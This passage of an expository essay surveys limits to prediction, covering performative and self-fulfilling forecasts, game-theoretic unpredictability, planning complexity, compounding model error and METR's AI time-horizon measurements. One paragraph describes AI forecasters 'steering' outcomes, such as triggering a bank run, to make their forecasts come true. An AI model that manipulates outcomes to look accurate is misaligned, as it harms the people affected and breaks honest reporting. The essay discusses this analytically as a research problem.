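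To find out how much of the rest was luck, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. Each user who shared a post passed it to each contact with a fixed probability. The ideal forecaster knew who had started the cascade and exactly how contagious the post was. When all posts were equally contagious, at a level that matched Twitter's average cascade, this forecaster reached an R² of 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15%, the maximum R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for every post, probably because more contagious posts produce larger and more erratic cascades. Imperfect knowledge reduced R² further. In one set of runs, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in estimating contagiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

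Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limits of prediction are not far from the scores they achieved on real data. This conclusion relies on a simulation that assumes a random draw decides whether each follower shares a post. On Twitter, that might depend on whether the follower is awake, bored or annoyed with the person posting. A forecaster who could observe these things would have information that the simulation treats as luck. The simulated limits therefore apply to a forecaster who knows the post and the person posting it, but not what each follower is doing at the time.

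### What a better forecaster could gain

A low score shows the limits only of the methods and data that produced it. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024), a response to Lundberg and colleagues, argues that error is irreducible only relative to a given set of information, and suggests that life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict. Lundberg and colleagues also define irreducible error relative to the recorded variables, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. They do expect forecasts from long-running surveys to remain poor. Government and company records cover many more people, but the researchers warn that these records may contain less useful information than survey answers do, and leave open how well such data could predict lives.

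With the same records, a better forecaster could reduce only the learning error. The teams competed in 2017, so their scores don't show how well a current language model would do with the same interviews. Its far wider background knowledge might help it do considerably better. But if nothing in the records pointed to the death of Bella's father, the model would need new observations to foresee it. Proving that accuracy has a limit for every forecaster requires showing that the missing facts can't be observed in advance or that the outcome depends on real chance. Music Lab comes closest to showing this, though even there a forecaster who knew each visitor personally might have done better.

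Some missing information arrives later. A film's total takings are much easier to predict after its opening weekend. Martin and colleagues call using such early results "peeking" and note that it generally beats forecasts made in advance. It helps a distributor adjust the marketing, but comes too late to help a studio decide which film to make. When Charles was nine, his mother could not have known that he would spend a school term playing games in the basement. After that term she became concerned and banned him from working down there, and by his own account he got As in the years that followed.

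## Predicting agents who react, and predicting oneself

If a perfect forecaster had told Charles's mother before his online term began that his grade average would be 1.75, she would probably have banned him from the basement sooner, and the forecast would have been wrong. The Fragile Families forecasts couldn't change the outcomes they predicted, because the organisers already had the outcome data.

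Publishing a forecast can make it false (self-defeating) or true (self-fulfilling). *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that such reactions make it impossible to forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone. He illustrated the problem with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes leaves London on the Dover train with his enemy Moriarty in pursuit. Holmes expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and wait at Dover, so he gets off early, at Canterbury, and escapes. But if Moriarty had foreseen this, he would have gone to Canterbury, and Holmes should have stayed on to Dover. Each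 step of reasoning reverses the answer, so they can never both settle on a choice and predict each other correctly.

### Forecasts that stay true after publication

Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon replied the same year in a paper on election forecasts. They asked whether a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can allow for the reaction in advance.

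Suppose that a candidate's supporters are less likely to vote the safer her lead looks. If a pollster publishes the forecast *p*, her actual share of the vote is

$$y = 0.60 - 0.2p$$

Suppose a candidate's vote share is 0.60 minus 0.2 times the share a pollster publicly forecasts for her. If the pollster forecasts 60%, she gets 48%, and if the forecast is 48%, she gets 50.4%. But a forecast of 50% comes true, because 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.50.

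The reaction doesn't have to follow a straight line. Let *R*(*p*) be the share that results when the pollster publishes *p*. Since both numbers lie between 0 and 1, *R*(*p*) − *p* can't be negative at *p* = 0 or positive at *p* = 1. If *R* is continuous (has no jumps), the difference must equal zero somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. Real vote counts go up in whole votes, but with a million voters these steps are too small to matter.

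The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction, including how far people believe the forecast. If only half as many voters reacted, the share would be 0.60 − 0.1*p*, and the correct forecast would be 54.5%. If the pollster still published 50%, the candidate would get 55%.

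In Palacio-Vera's own model, the forecaster needs less knowledge in some cases. The model distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding traffic, from people who do the same, such as depositors in a bank run. If enough people do the opposite, and everyone revises their expectations after an error, the forecaster can make a correct public forecast without knowing how many people believe it. If everyone does what they expect others to do, any forecast that they all believe can come true, so the forecaster's main problem is being believed.

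Economies with many markets are harder to predict. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Correcting the forecast after each result

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react to a forecast can publish one, see what happens and try again. If the pollster starts at 60% and then uses each result as the next forecast, the forecasts are 60%, 48%, 50.4% and 49.92%, and they soon settle at 50%. Each error is one-fifth the size of the one before.

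This fails if voters react too strongly. Suppose the share is 1.25 − 1.5*p*, cut off at 0% and 100%. A forecast of 50% would still come true, but a pollster who started at 60% would then publish 35%, 72.5% and 16%, before alternating between 100% and 0%.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same process in machine learning. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, it uses data that the old model has influenced. The paper calls a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces.

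They proved that retraining reaches a stable model under three conditions. The loss, which is the measure of error that training minimises, must curve upward by at least an amount γ everywhere as the model's parameters change. The slope of the loss must change by at most β for each unit of change in the data. And the data must not react too strongly to the model:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

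Here ε is the most that the data distribution can move per unit change in the model's parameters. After each round, the distance to the stable model is at most εβ/γ times its previous size. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so ε must be less than 1 to guarantee convergence. This is why the pollster's forecasts settle when voters react with a strength of 0.2 but not 1.5.

If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a loss that doesn't curve, where the model swings between 1 and −1 however weak the reaction is. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems. In the example with strongly reacting voters, a pollster who publishes the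 average of the last two results gradually gets to 50%.

### An opponent who does the opposite

If the reaction changes abruptly as the forecast changes, there may be no forecast that comes true. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one-half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Repeated retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0, and no forecast between them comes true either. An opponent who sees the forecast and always does the opposite produces this kind of reaction.

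Randomising offers a partial way out. John von Neumann and Morgenstern applied it to Holmes and Moriarty in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They gave Moriarty a score of 100 for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover to the Continent, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty waits at Dover. Moriarty's best strategy is to go to Dover with probability 0.6, and Holmes's is to get off at Canterbury with probability 0.6. Moriarty then averages 40 whichever station Holmes chooses, and if both follow their best strategies, he catches Holmes 48% of the time. Neither man gains from knowing the other's probabilities, so the second-guessing stops, but neither can predict which station the other will choose.

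Randomising also helps with published forecasts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can be right on average, however abruptly people react to the forecast. The forecaster can learn to do this from observed outcomes, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of outcomes.

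For example, a forecaster facing the opponent who always does the opposite can toss a coin to choose between publishing 49.99% and 50%. The event happens after every forecast of 49.99% and never after a forecast of 50%, so it happens about half the time, as forecast. Anyone who treats the two numbers as practically the same will find nothing wrong. Yet the forecasts explain none of the variance, because they are always about 50%.

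Forecasts that are right on average can also be much less accurate than others the forecaster could have published. Suppose depositors will certainly start a bank run if the regulator forecasts a 100% chance of one, certainly won't if the forecast is 0%, and have a 50% chance of starting one if the forecast is 50%. A regulator who publishes 0% or 100% will be right every time, while one who publishes 50% will be right on average but never know whether a run is coming. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves a similar result for retraining, where the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best available one.

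Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it steering when a forecaster becomes more accurate by changing the outcome instead of learning about it. In the bank example, a regulator who cared only about accuracy would be just as happy to cause a run as to prevent one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) raises this problem for AI forecasters and suggests training a model to treat the outcome as fixed while it adjusts its forecast, then repeating the process with the new outcome. The model would report honestly, but it could still settle on the forecast that causes a bank run. Which self-fulfilling forecast it reached would depend on things like its starting point, not on any goal of its own.

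### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

Prediction can fail even if nobody publishes a forecast and the players only watch each other's actions. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, show this with the game of matching pennies. Every day, players A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, B gives A a prize; otherwise A gives B one. When the prize is a dollar, each player's best strategy is to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Neither can predict tomorrow's coin, but each can correctly predict the other's probabilities, which is all Foster and Young require.

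The prizes then change. A gets an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. B gets a Coke if only A's coin shows heads and a bag of chips if only B's does. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize or minds paying for it.

Suppose B has been alternating, so A expects tails tomorrow and decides to play tails. If B is good at predicting, she expects this and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. If both players choose a side for certain, they can't both have predicted correctly, because one would have wanted to switch. For both to predict correctly, at least one must randomise and the other must know the probabilities.

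But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both options are worth exactly the same to her. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127, this requires

$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

where *u* is how much B values each result. The left side is the value of playing heads and the right side the value of playing tails. B's forecast depends on the coins she has seen, so on any given day there are only finitely many forecasts she could have made. Her tastes, however, can take any value in a continuous range, so the probability that they satisfy the equation exactly is zero. The same is true of A. Both therefore choose a side for certain, and at least one of them has made a bad prediction.

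This simple argument applies to players who ignore how today's choice will affect later days. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It assumes that both players are perfectly rational, that they learn about each other only from past play, and that they are only slightly uncertain about each other's tastes. The game must also resemble matching pennies: one player's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium requires both to randomise over all their actions. Under these conditions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. According to the published abstract, the predicted probabilities are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

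The result depends heavily on perfect rationality. A player who didn't mind losing a fraction of a cent could randomise when her options were almost equally good, and her opponent might then learn her probabilities. Foster and Young also cite Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who had proved that rational players do learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet in games like this one. An outside observer may still find regularities. Under one simple learning rule, for instance, the long-run share of heads approaches its equilibrium value even though the players keep mispredicting each other.

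### Predictors that are part of what they predict

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no machine can completely predict its own future, even in a world that follows Newton's laws. The machine's future includes the calculation it is doing, so to finish the prediction before the predicted state arrives, it would have to run through its own steps faster than it runs. This is true even if the machine has a complete description of itself, as a computer program can when it contains and prints its own full text. The argument applies only to predictions in full detail, so a computer with a timer that will switch it off at midnight can still predict that it will be off at one minute past.

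In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper extended this to human history. He argued that history depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and that we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow, so nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. His argument rules out stating a discovery before anyone has made it, but other predictions about knowledge remain possible. Researchers running a drug trial don't know in March what results they will have in December, but they can predict that they will have some and plan for both success and failure.

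Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. He imagined someone who wants to prove a predictor wrong. The predictor gains nothing by keeping the prediction secret if she has the same data, laws and ability to calculate, because she can work out the prediction herself and do the opposite.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed that both the predictor and the person being predicted have time to finish their calculations. Suppose each works by simulating the other. She needs more steps than the predictor to copy the prediction and reverse it, and the predictor needs more steps than she does to follow her whole calculation. Each could have enough time if the other's calculation were fixed, but they can't both have enough at once. The prediction may succeed if the predictor is faster, and she may escape it if she computes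 faster.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a related result that doesn't depend on time or computing power. He describes a predictor as a device with a setup (including the question someone asks it) and a yes-or-no conclusion. Both are facts about the universe that contains the device. The device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "does the quantity have this value?"

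Every device fails on some quantity. The simplest example is its own answer. If someone asks the device whether it will answer "no", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. Wolpert shows that the same problem can arise with questions about the distant future. In a deterministic universe, the possible states in which the device displays "yes" at noon lead to a particular set of states at midnight. If the device must display at noon whether the universe will be outside this set at midnight, its answer will be wrong, even if someone has programmed the right answer into it. The universe will be inside the set if the device displays "yes" and outside it if the device displays "no".

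Wolpert also proved that two devices can't infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. If they could, some setup of device A would guarantee that it gives the same answer as device B, and some setup of B would guarantee that it gives the opposite answer to A. Using both setups together would make the answers both the same and opposite, which is impossible. One device may still infer the other. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) notes that Laplace could build a second demon to answer the question the first can't, but that Laplace and all his demons together also count as one device, which can't answer some other question.

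These theorems concern guaranteed answers to every possible question. Wolpert also proved that for any single quantity, some conceivable device could infer it, and he notes that people often care about only a limited set of questions. He rejects the broader claim that a prediction can't account for its own effects, because engineers already know how to design control systems that do this.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

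A short proof shows that no computer program can learn to predict every computable sequence. Let *f* be any program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and predicts the next one. Build a sequence by always choosing the opposite bit:

$$x_{n+1} = 1 - f(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_n)$$

A computer can generate this sequence by running *f* and flipping each prediction, so *f* is wrong at every step. For example, if *f* starts by guessing 0 and afterwards predicts that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a pattern a person would spot at once. This is a diagonal argument, and Turing's proof about the halting problem also uses one.

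The problem remains even if *f* chooses its predictions at random. The generator can estimate which bit *f* is less likely to predict and output that one, so *f* does no better than guessing.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses this argument to show that powerful predictors must be complex. He measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The sequence that defeats *f* needs only the program for *f* plus a few instructions to reverse its output, so it is hardly more complex than *f*. If a predictor eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, making only finitely many mistakes on each, then the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity greater than *n*. The predictor must therefore have a complexity of at least about *n*.

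A simple program can still predict some very complex sequences. A program that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that becomes all zeros, even if a million random bits come first. The limit applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

In practice, program length is not a severe restriction. A predictor that could learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits would need to be only slightly longer than that, or about 125 kilobytes. But Legg's predictor runs every program of up to that length in parallel, which would take far too much computing for any real machine. It also requires the number of those programs that never stop producing output, which no algorithm can compute in general.

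### When prediction runs one way

An agent can defeat a predictor only if it knows or works out the prediction, wants to make it false, and is able to act differently. Most agents don't meet all these conditions. A supermarket can forecast tomorrow's milk sales because its customers don't know the forecast and wouldn't change their shopping to spoil it if they did.

A predictor with a large enough advantage in computing can also predict an agent that does want to resist. As with rule 110, a much faster computer that has a deterministic program's code and inputs can run the program ahead of time. The program may be written to simulate the computer and do the opposite of what it predicts, but it is too slow to do so in time. Lewis and Richardson left this case open. The proofs of Wolpert and of Foster and Young also allow one agent to predict another, as long as the prediction isn't mutual.

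Greater intelligence is less helpful against an agent who randomises. A child who tosses a fair coin in matching pennies will win half the time on average against any opponent who can't foresee the toss. But randomising can lead to much worse results when one option is clearly better. If a commuter tossed a coin each morning to choose between the train and the slower bus, nobody could predict which she would take, but she would arrive late about half the time.

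## How forecast errors and search costs limit plans

Even when nobody reacts to a forecast, an agent may be unable to turn good short-range predictions into a good long plan. Comparing all the possible sequences of actions takes time, and their number grows exponentially with their length. Small errors in the agent's predictions can also build up from one step to the next.

### A coffee machine as a decision process

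A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a planning problem. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on earlier events.

Suppose a café owner has a coffee machine that either works or is broken beyond repair. Each morning she chooses whether to run it hard or gently. Running it hard earns 1 unit, a full day's takings, but carries a 1% chance that the machine breaks that night. Running it gently earns 0.9 units and never breaks it. A broken machine earns nothing.

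The best choice depends on how much she cares about later takings. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every day she has to wait for it. Earning 1 unit every day for ever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). This is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so 1/(1−γ) is a rough measure of how many days ahead matter to her. Her two policies are worth

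$$V_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{1-0.99\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{gentle}} = \frac{0.9}{1-\gamma}$$

When the discount factor γ is 0.9, running the machine hard is worth 9.2 and running it gently is worth 9.0. When γ is 0.99, running it hard is worth 50.3 and running it gently is worth 90, so gentle running is better for an owner who cares about the next few months.

In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent cannot see the state directly. For example, a machine may have a crack that its owner cannot see. A cracked machine rattles on 80% of mornings and an intact one on 20%. If the owner initially puts the probability of a crack at 10%, one rattle raises it to 0.08/0.26, or 31%. Her best action depends on this probability, which depends on every rattle and every quiet morning so far.

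### The cost of searching further ahead

If a planner can choose among *k* actions at each step, there are *kᵈ* possible sequences of *d* actions. Ten actions at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ sequences, and a planner who checks them all needs ten times as much computing power to look one step further. More computing power therefore extends this kind of search about as slowly as better measurement extends forecasts of a chaotic system.

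When there are few states, a planner can avoid most of this work by starting at the end. The owner finds the best action for each state on the last day, then uses those results for the day before, working back to the first day. Planning a year this way takes several hundred small calculations instead of checking all 2³⁶⁵ sequences of hard and gentle days. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning is P-complete when the agent can see the state. Predicting rule 110 is also P-complete. A computer can solve the planning problem in time that grows polynomially with the number of states, but a situation described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states.

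They also proved that planning up to a deadline is PSPACE-complete when the agent can't see the state. This makes it at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer scientists widely believe the hardest of these take exponential time. In the café, 30 mornings of rattling or silence can form more than a billion different histories, and the owner may need a different action after each.

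*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that, without a deadline, no algorithm can decide for every partially observed problem whether some plan of any length succeeds with more than a given probability. Discounting makes this less serious in practice. With γ at 0.99, a planner who ignores everything after day 460 loses less than 1 unit out of a possible 100.

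*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) gives a method for planning with only a simulator when there are too many states to list. From the present state, the planner tries each of the *k* actions *C* times in the simulator, does the same from every state it reaches, and continues to depth *H*. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples and choosing the best action at each point. This takes about (*kC*)*ᴴ* simulated steps, regardless of the number of states. With two actions and ten samples of each, that is 3.2 million steps at depth 5 and about 10 trillion at depth 10.

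Kearns and colleagues also proved that any planner relying only on a simulator sometimes needs exponentially many runs. Suppose a lock has 20 two-way switches and only one setting opens it. If a partly correct setting gives no clue, a planner may have to try about a million settings. Most practical problems do give clues. Chess programs, for example, stop searching after some number of moves and estimate how good each position is.

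### How a small model error grows

Suppose a planner can search without limit, but its model of the world is slightly wrong. The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's value when that value is estimated with the model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a short proof.

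Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that the model gets them right. Let *P*(*s′*) be the true probability that the next state is *s′* when the agent follows the policy, and *P̂*(*s′*) the model's probability. The two never differ by more than ε on the probability of any event one step ahead. If *V* is the policy's true value and *V̂* its value in the model, then

$$V(s)-\hat V(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big] + \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s')-\hat P(s')\big]\hat V(s')$$

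The first sum is the error carried back from later states. If *D* is the largest error in any state, this part is at most γ*D*. The second sum is the new error from mispredicting one step. Since values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), it adds at most γε/(1−γ). So *D* ≤ γ*D* + γε/(1−γ), which rearranges to

$$D \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because one wrong prediction can distort the agent's estimate of everything after that step, and the agent can make such an error at every step. Multiplying the effective horizon by ten can therefore multiply the error by about a hundred.

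In the café example, an owner who doesn't know that running the machine hard can break it has a model that is wrong by only 1% a day. With γ at 0.99, she values running it hard at 100 instead of 50.3. With γ at 0.9, the same mistake makes her value it at 10 instead of 9.2.

For the 0.99 case, the lemma bounds the error at 99, about twice the actual 49.7. Lobel and Parr derived a bound that gives exactly 49.7 here and proved that it can't be improved (*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, 2024). The original lemma is accurate when the model error is very small, but its bound becomes looser as that error grows.

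A planner can misjudge the value of policies and still choose the best one, if its model overrates them all equally. A more accurate model can also produce worse plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned model on a navigation task. The version with the smallest one-step prediction error produced the worst plans for distant goals. The versions also differed in how much recent history they used, which may explain the result.

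### When a shorter planning horizon works better

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it can usefully work out the consequences of its actions. If its model is inaccurate, looking further ahead can make its decisions worse.

Suppose that hard running breaks the coffee machine on one night in 2,000, but the owner has seen one failure in 50 nights and so estimates the risk at 2%. If she plans with her real γ of 0.99, she values hard running at 34 and gentle running at 90, so she runs the machine gently. If she plans with a γ of 0.8, she values hard running at 4.6 and gentle running at 4.5, so she runs it hard. At the true failure rate and her real γ, hard running is worth 95. She does better with the lower γ because it gives less weight to the distant future, which her model predicts poorly.

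This depends on which way her estimate is wrong. If the true risk were 1% but she had seen no failures, she would run the machine hard whichever γ she used, so a shorter horizon would not help. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) made a more general case for shorter horizons in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. An agent with γ = 0 chooses the action with the best immediate reward, so errors in its predictions of later states can't mislead it. As γ rises, more policies could be best under some set of transition probabilities, so noise in the data is more likely to make the wrong one look best. This resembles overfitting, where a flexible statistical model fits the noise in its training data.

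The paper's bound on the agent's loss has two parts. The first comes from giving later rewards too little weight, and it shrinks as the discount factor used for planning, γ, approaches the real one. The second comes from model error, and it shrinks with more data but grows with the planning horizon, which a higher γ lengthens. The best γ for planning is therefore often lower than the real one, and in the paper's experiments it rose as the agent got more data.

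Experiments with learned models show a similar trade-off. In *HaM-World* (2026), simulated robots planned a few steps ahead, took one step, observed the result and planned again. Looking 6 to 14 steps ahead gave the best scores on all four tasks. At 20 steps, planning took at least three times as long as at the standard six, and scores on three tasks were 9% to 86% lower.

It is harder to train a model to predict further ahead. Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, proved that for chaotic systems the error surface that training descends gets exponentially rougher as the training horizon grows. Models trained only on short horizons are easier to fit, but their long-range forecasts are exponentially worse. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use the difficulty of long-horizon training in an argument about how much AI systems would gain from long-term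 goals.

### Twenty steps in a row

Some plans fail if any step fails. If such a plan has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the agent notices every failure and can retry the step once, a step fails only when both attempts do, which happens 0.25% of the time. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.9975²⁰, or 95%.

This assumes that failures are independent, both between steps and between the two attempts at one step. Retrying with the same wrong password, for example, will fail again. It also assumes that the agent can undo the damage from a failed attempt. An agent that notices only 80% of its failures completes the plan 79% of the time. Without retries, each step would have to succeed 99.7% of the time for the plan to succeed 95% of the time, so checking each step can help more than making the steps more reliable. Physical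 control systems such as thermostats also use feedback to correct errors.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic for AI language models. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the model never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With *s* at 50%, a model that is right 99% of the time on each step can complete about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% doubles this to 138. An improvement that looks tiny on a single-step test can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

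Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models have a constant error rate. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, and named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

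Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the earlier answers in each model's record. Some models did worse late in a long run even when every earlier answer was correct, but all of them did worse still when the record contained errors. Larger models handled long records better but still made more mistakes when the record contained their earlier ones. Asking ordinary models to write out their reasoning first did not solve this. But Qwen3's "thinking" models, trained by reinforcement learning (which rewards good results) to reason before each answer, stayed about as accurate however many errors the record contained.

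In the same study, GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions in one turn with at least 80% success, and Claude 4 Sonnet could do 432. By the formula, these correspond to step accuracies of 99.990% and 99.948%. The models were from 2025, the task was artificial, and the scoring gave no credit for correcting an earlier mistake. An agent that can test its work may do much better than its error rate suggests.

### METR's time horizons

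METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI agent can complete, based on how long the task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its regularly updated results page, defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. An agent may have the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task would then have a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be about 0.32 (ln 0.8/ln 0.5) times its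 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit this prediction. Its 50% horizon on METR's older set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes. *The Autonomous Frontier* gives the confidence interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord abandoned the constant rate. A reanalysis had fitted curves in which the chance of still being on track after time *t* is

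$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls during the task if *k* is less than 1. *k* was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans. With *k* at 0.6, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes than a constant failure rate would give. But Ord notes that another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with high reliability.

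A falling curve of this kind doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, and an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on those and 10 hours on the rest. Its failure rate stays constant during each task, but because it fails quickly on the hard tasks, its 80% horizon across all tasks is 7 minutes, about one-sixth of its 50% horizon of 44 minutes. Ord raised this possibility in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's usual success curve can never rule out a failure rate that rises during each task.

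Zhao suggests running each task twice. If the failure rate is constant within a task, succeeding twice on a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once on an equally hard 60-minute task. The horizon for two successes should therefore be half the ordinary horizon. It would be less than half if the failure rate fell during a task, and more than half if the rate rose. In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. Five leading models appeared to have a rising rate in the older data, but in the newer data the result depended on whether METR had timed humans or estimated how long they would take.

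These results assume that repeated runs are independent and that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. The data can't confirm either assumption. An apparent rise in the rate might only mean that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than human working time, so neither Ord's falling rate nor a rising one is well established.

The horizons have since grown much longer. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

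The exact lengths are uncertain. For the previous version of its test, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI agents, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

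### Long tasks and distant events

The length of tasks that AI can complete on METR's test may not carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data like these to argue that METR's test overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do. However, the two sets of tasks differ in more than messiness. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, so the average depends heavily on the mix of work.

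METR's update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

An agent's time horizon measures how much work it can complete, so even a perfect measurement would not show how far ahead the agent can foresee events. The work is mostly self-contained software tasks where the agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. Ord points out that METR's original tasks involved no other agents and could all be scored automatically. An agent that spends an hour writing a program that would take a person 40 hours doesn't have to predict what the world will be like 40 hours later.

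## Feedback and control without long-range forecasts

An agent that can check and correct its work, as a programmer does by testing her code, needs to predict only as far as its next useful correction. This can work even where prediction errors grow too fast for any long-range forecast.

Suppose that an object is *x* millimetres from where it should be. The distance grows fivefold at every step, but a controller can shift the object by an amount *u*:

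$$x_{t+1} = 5x_t + u_t$$

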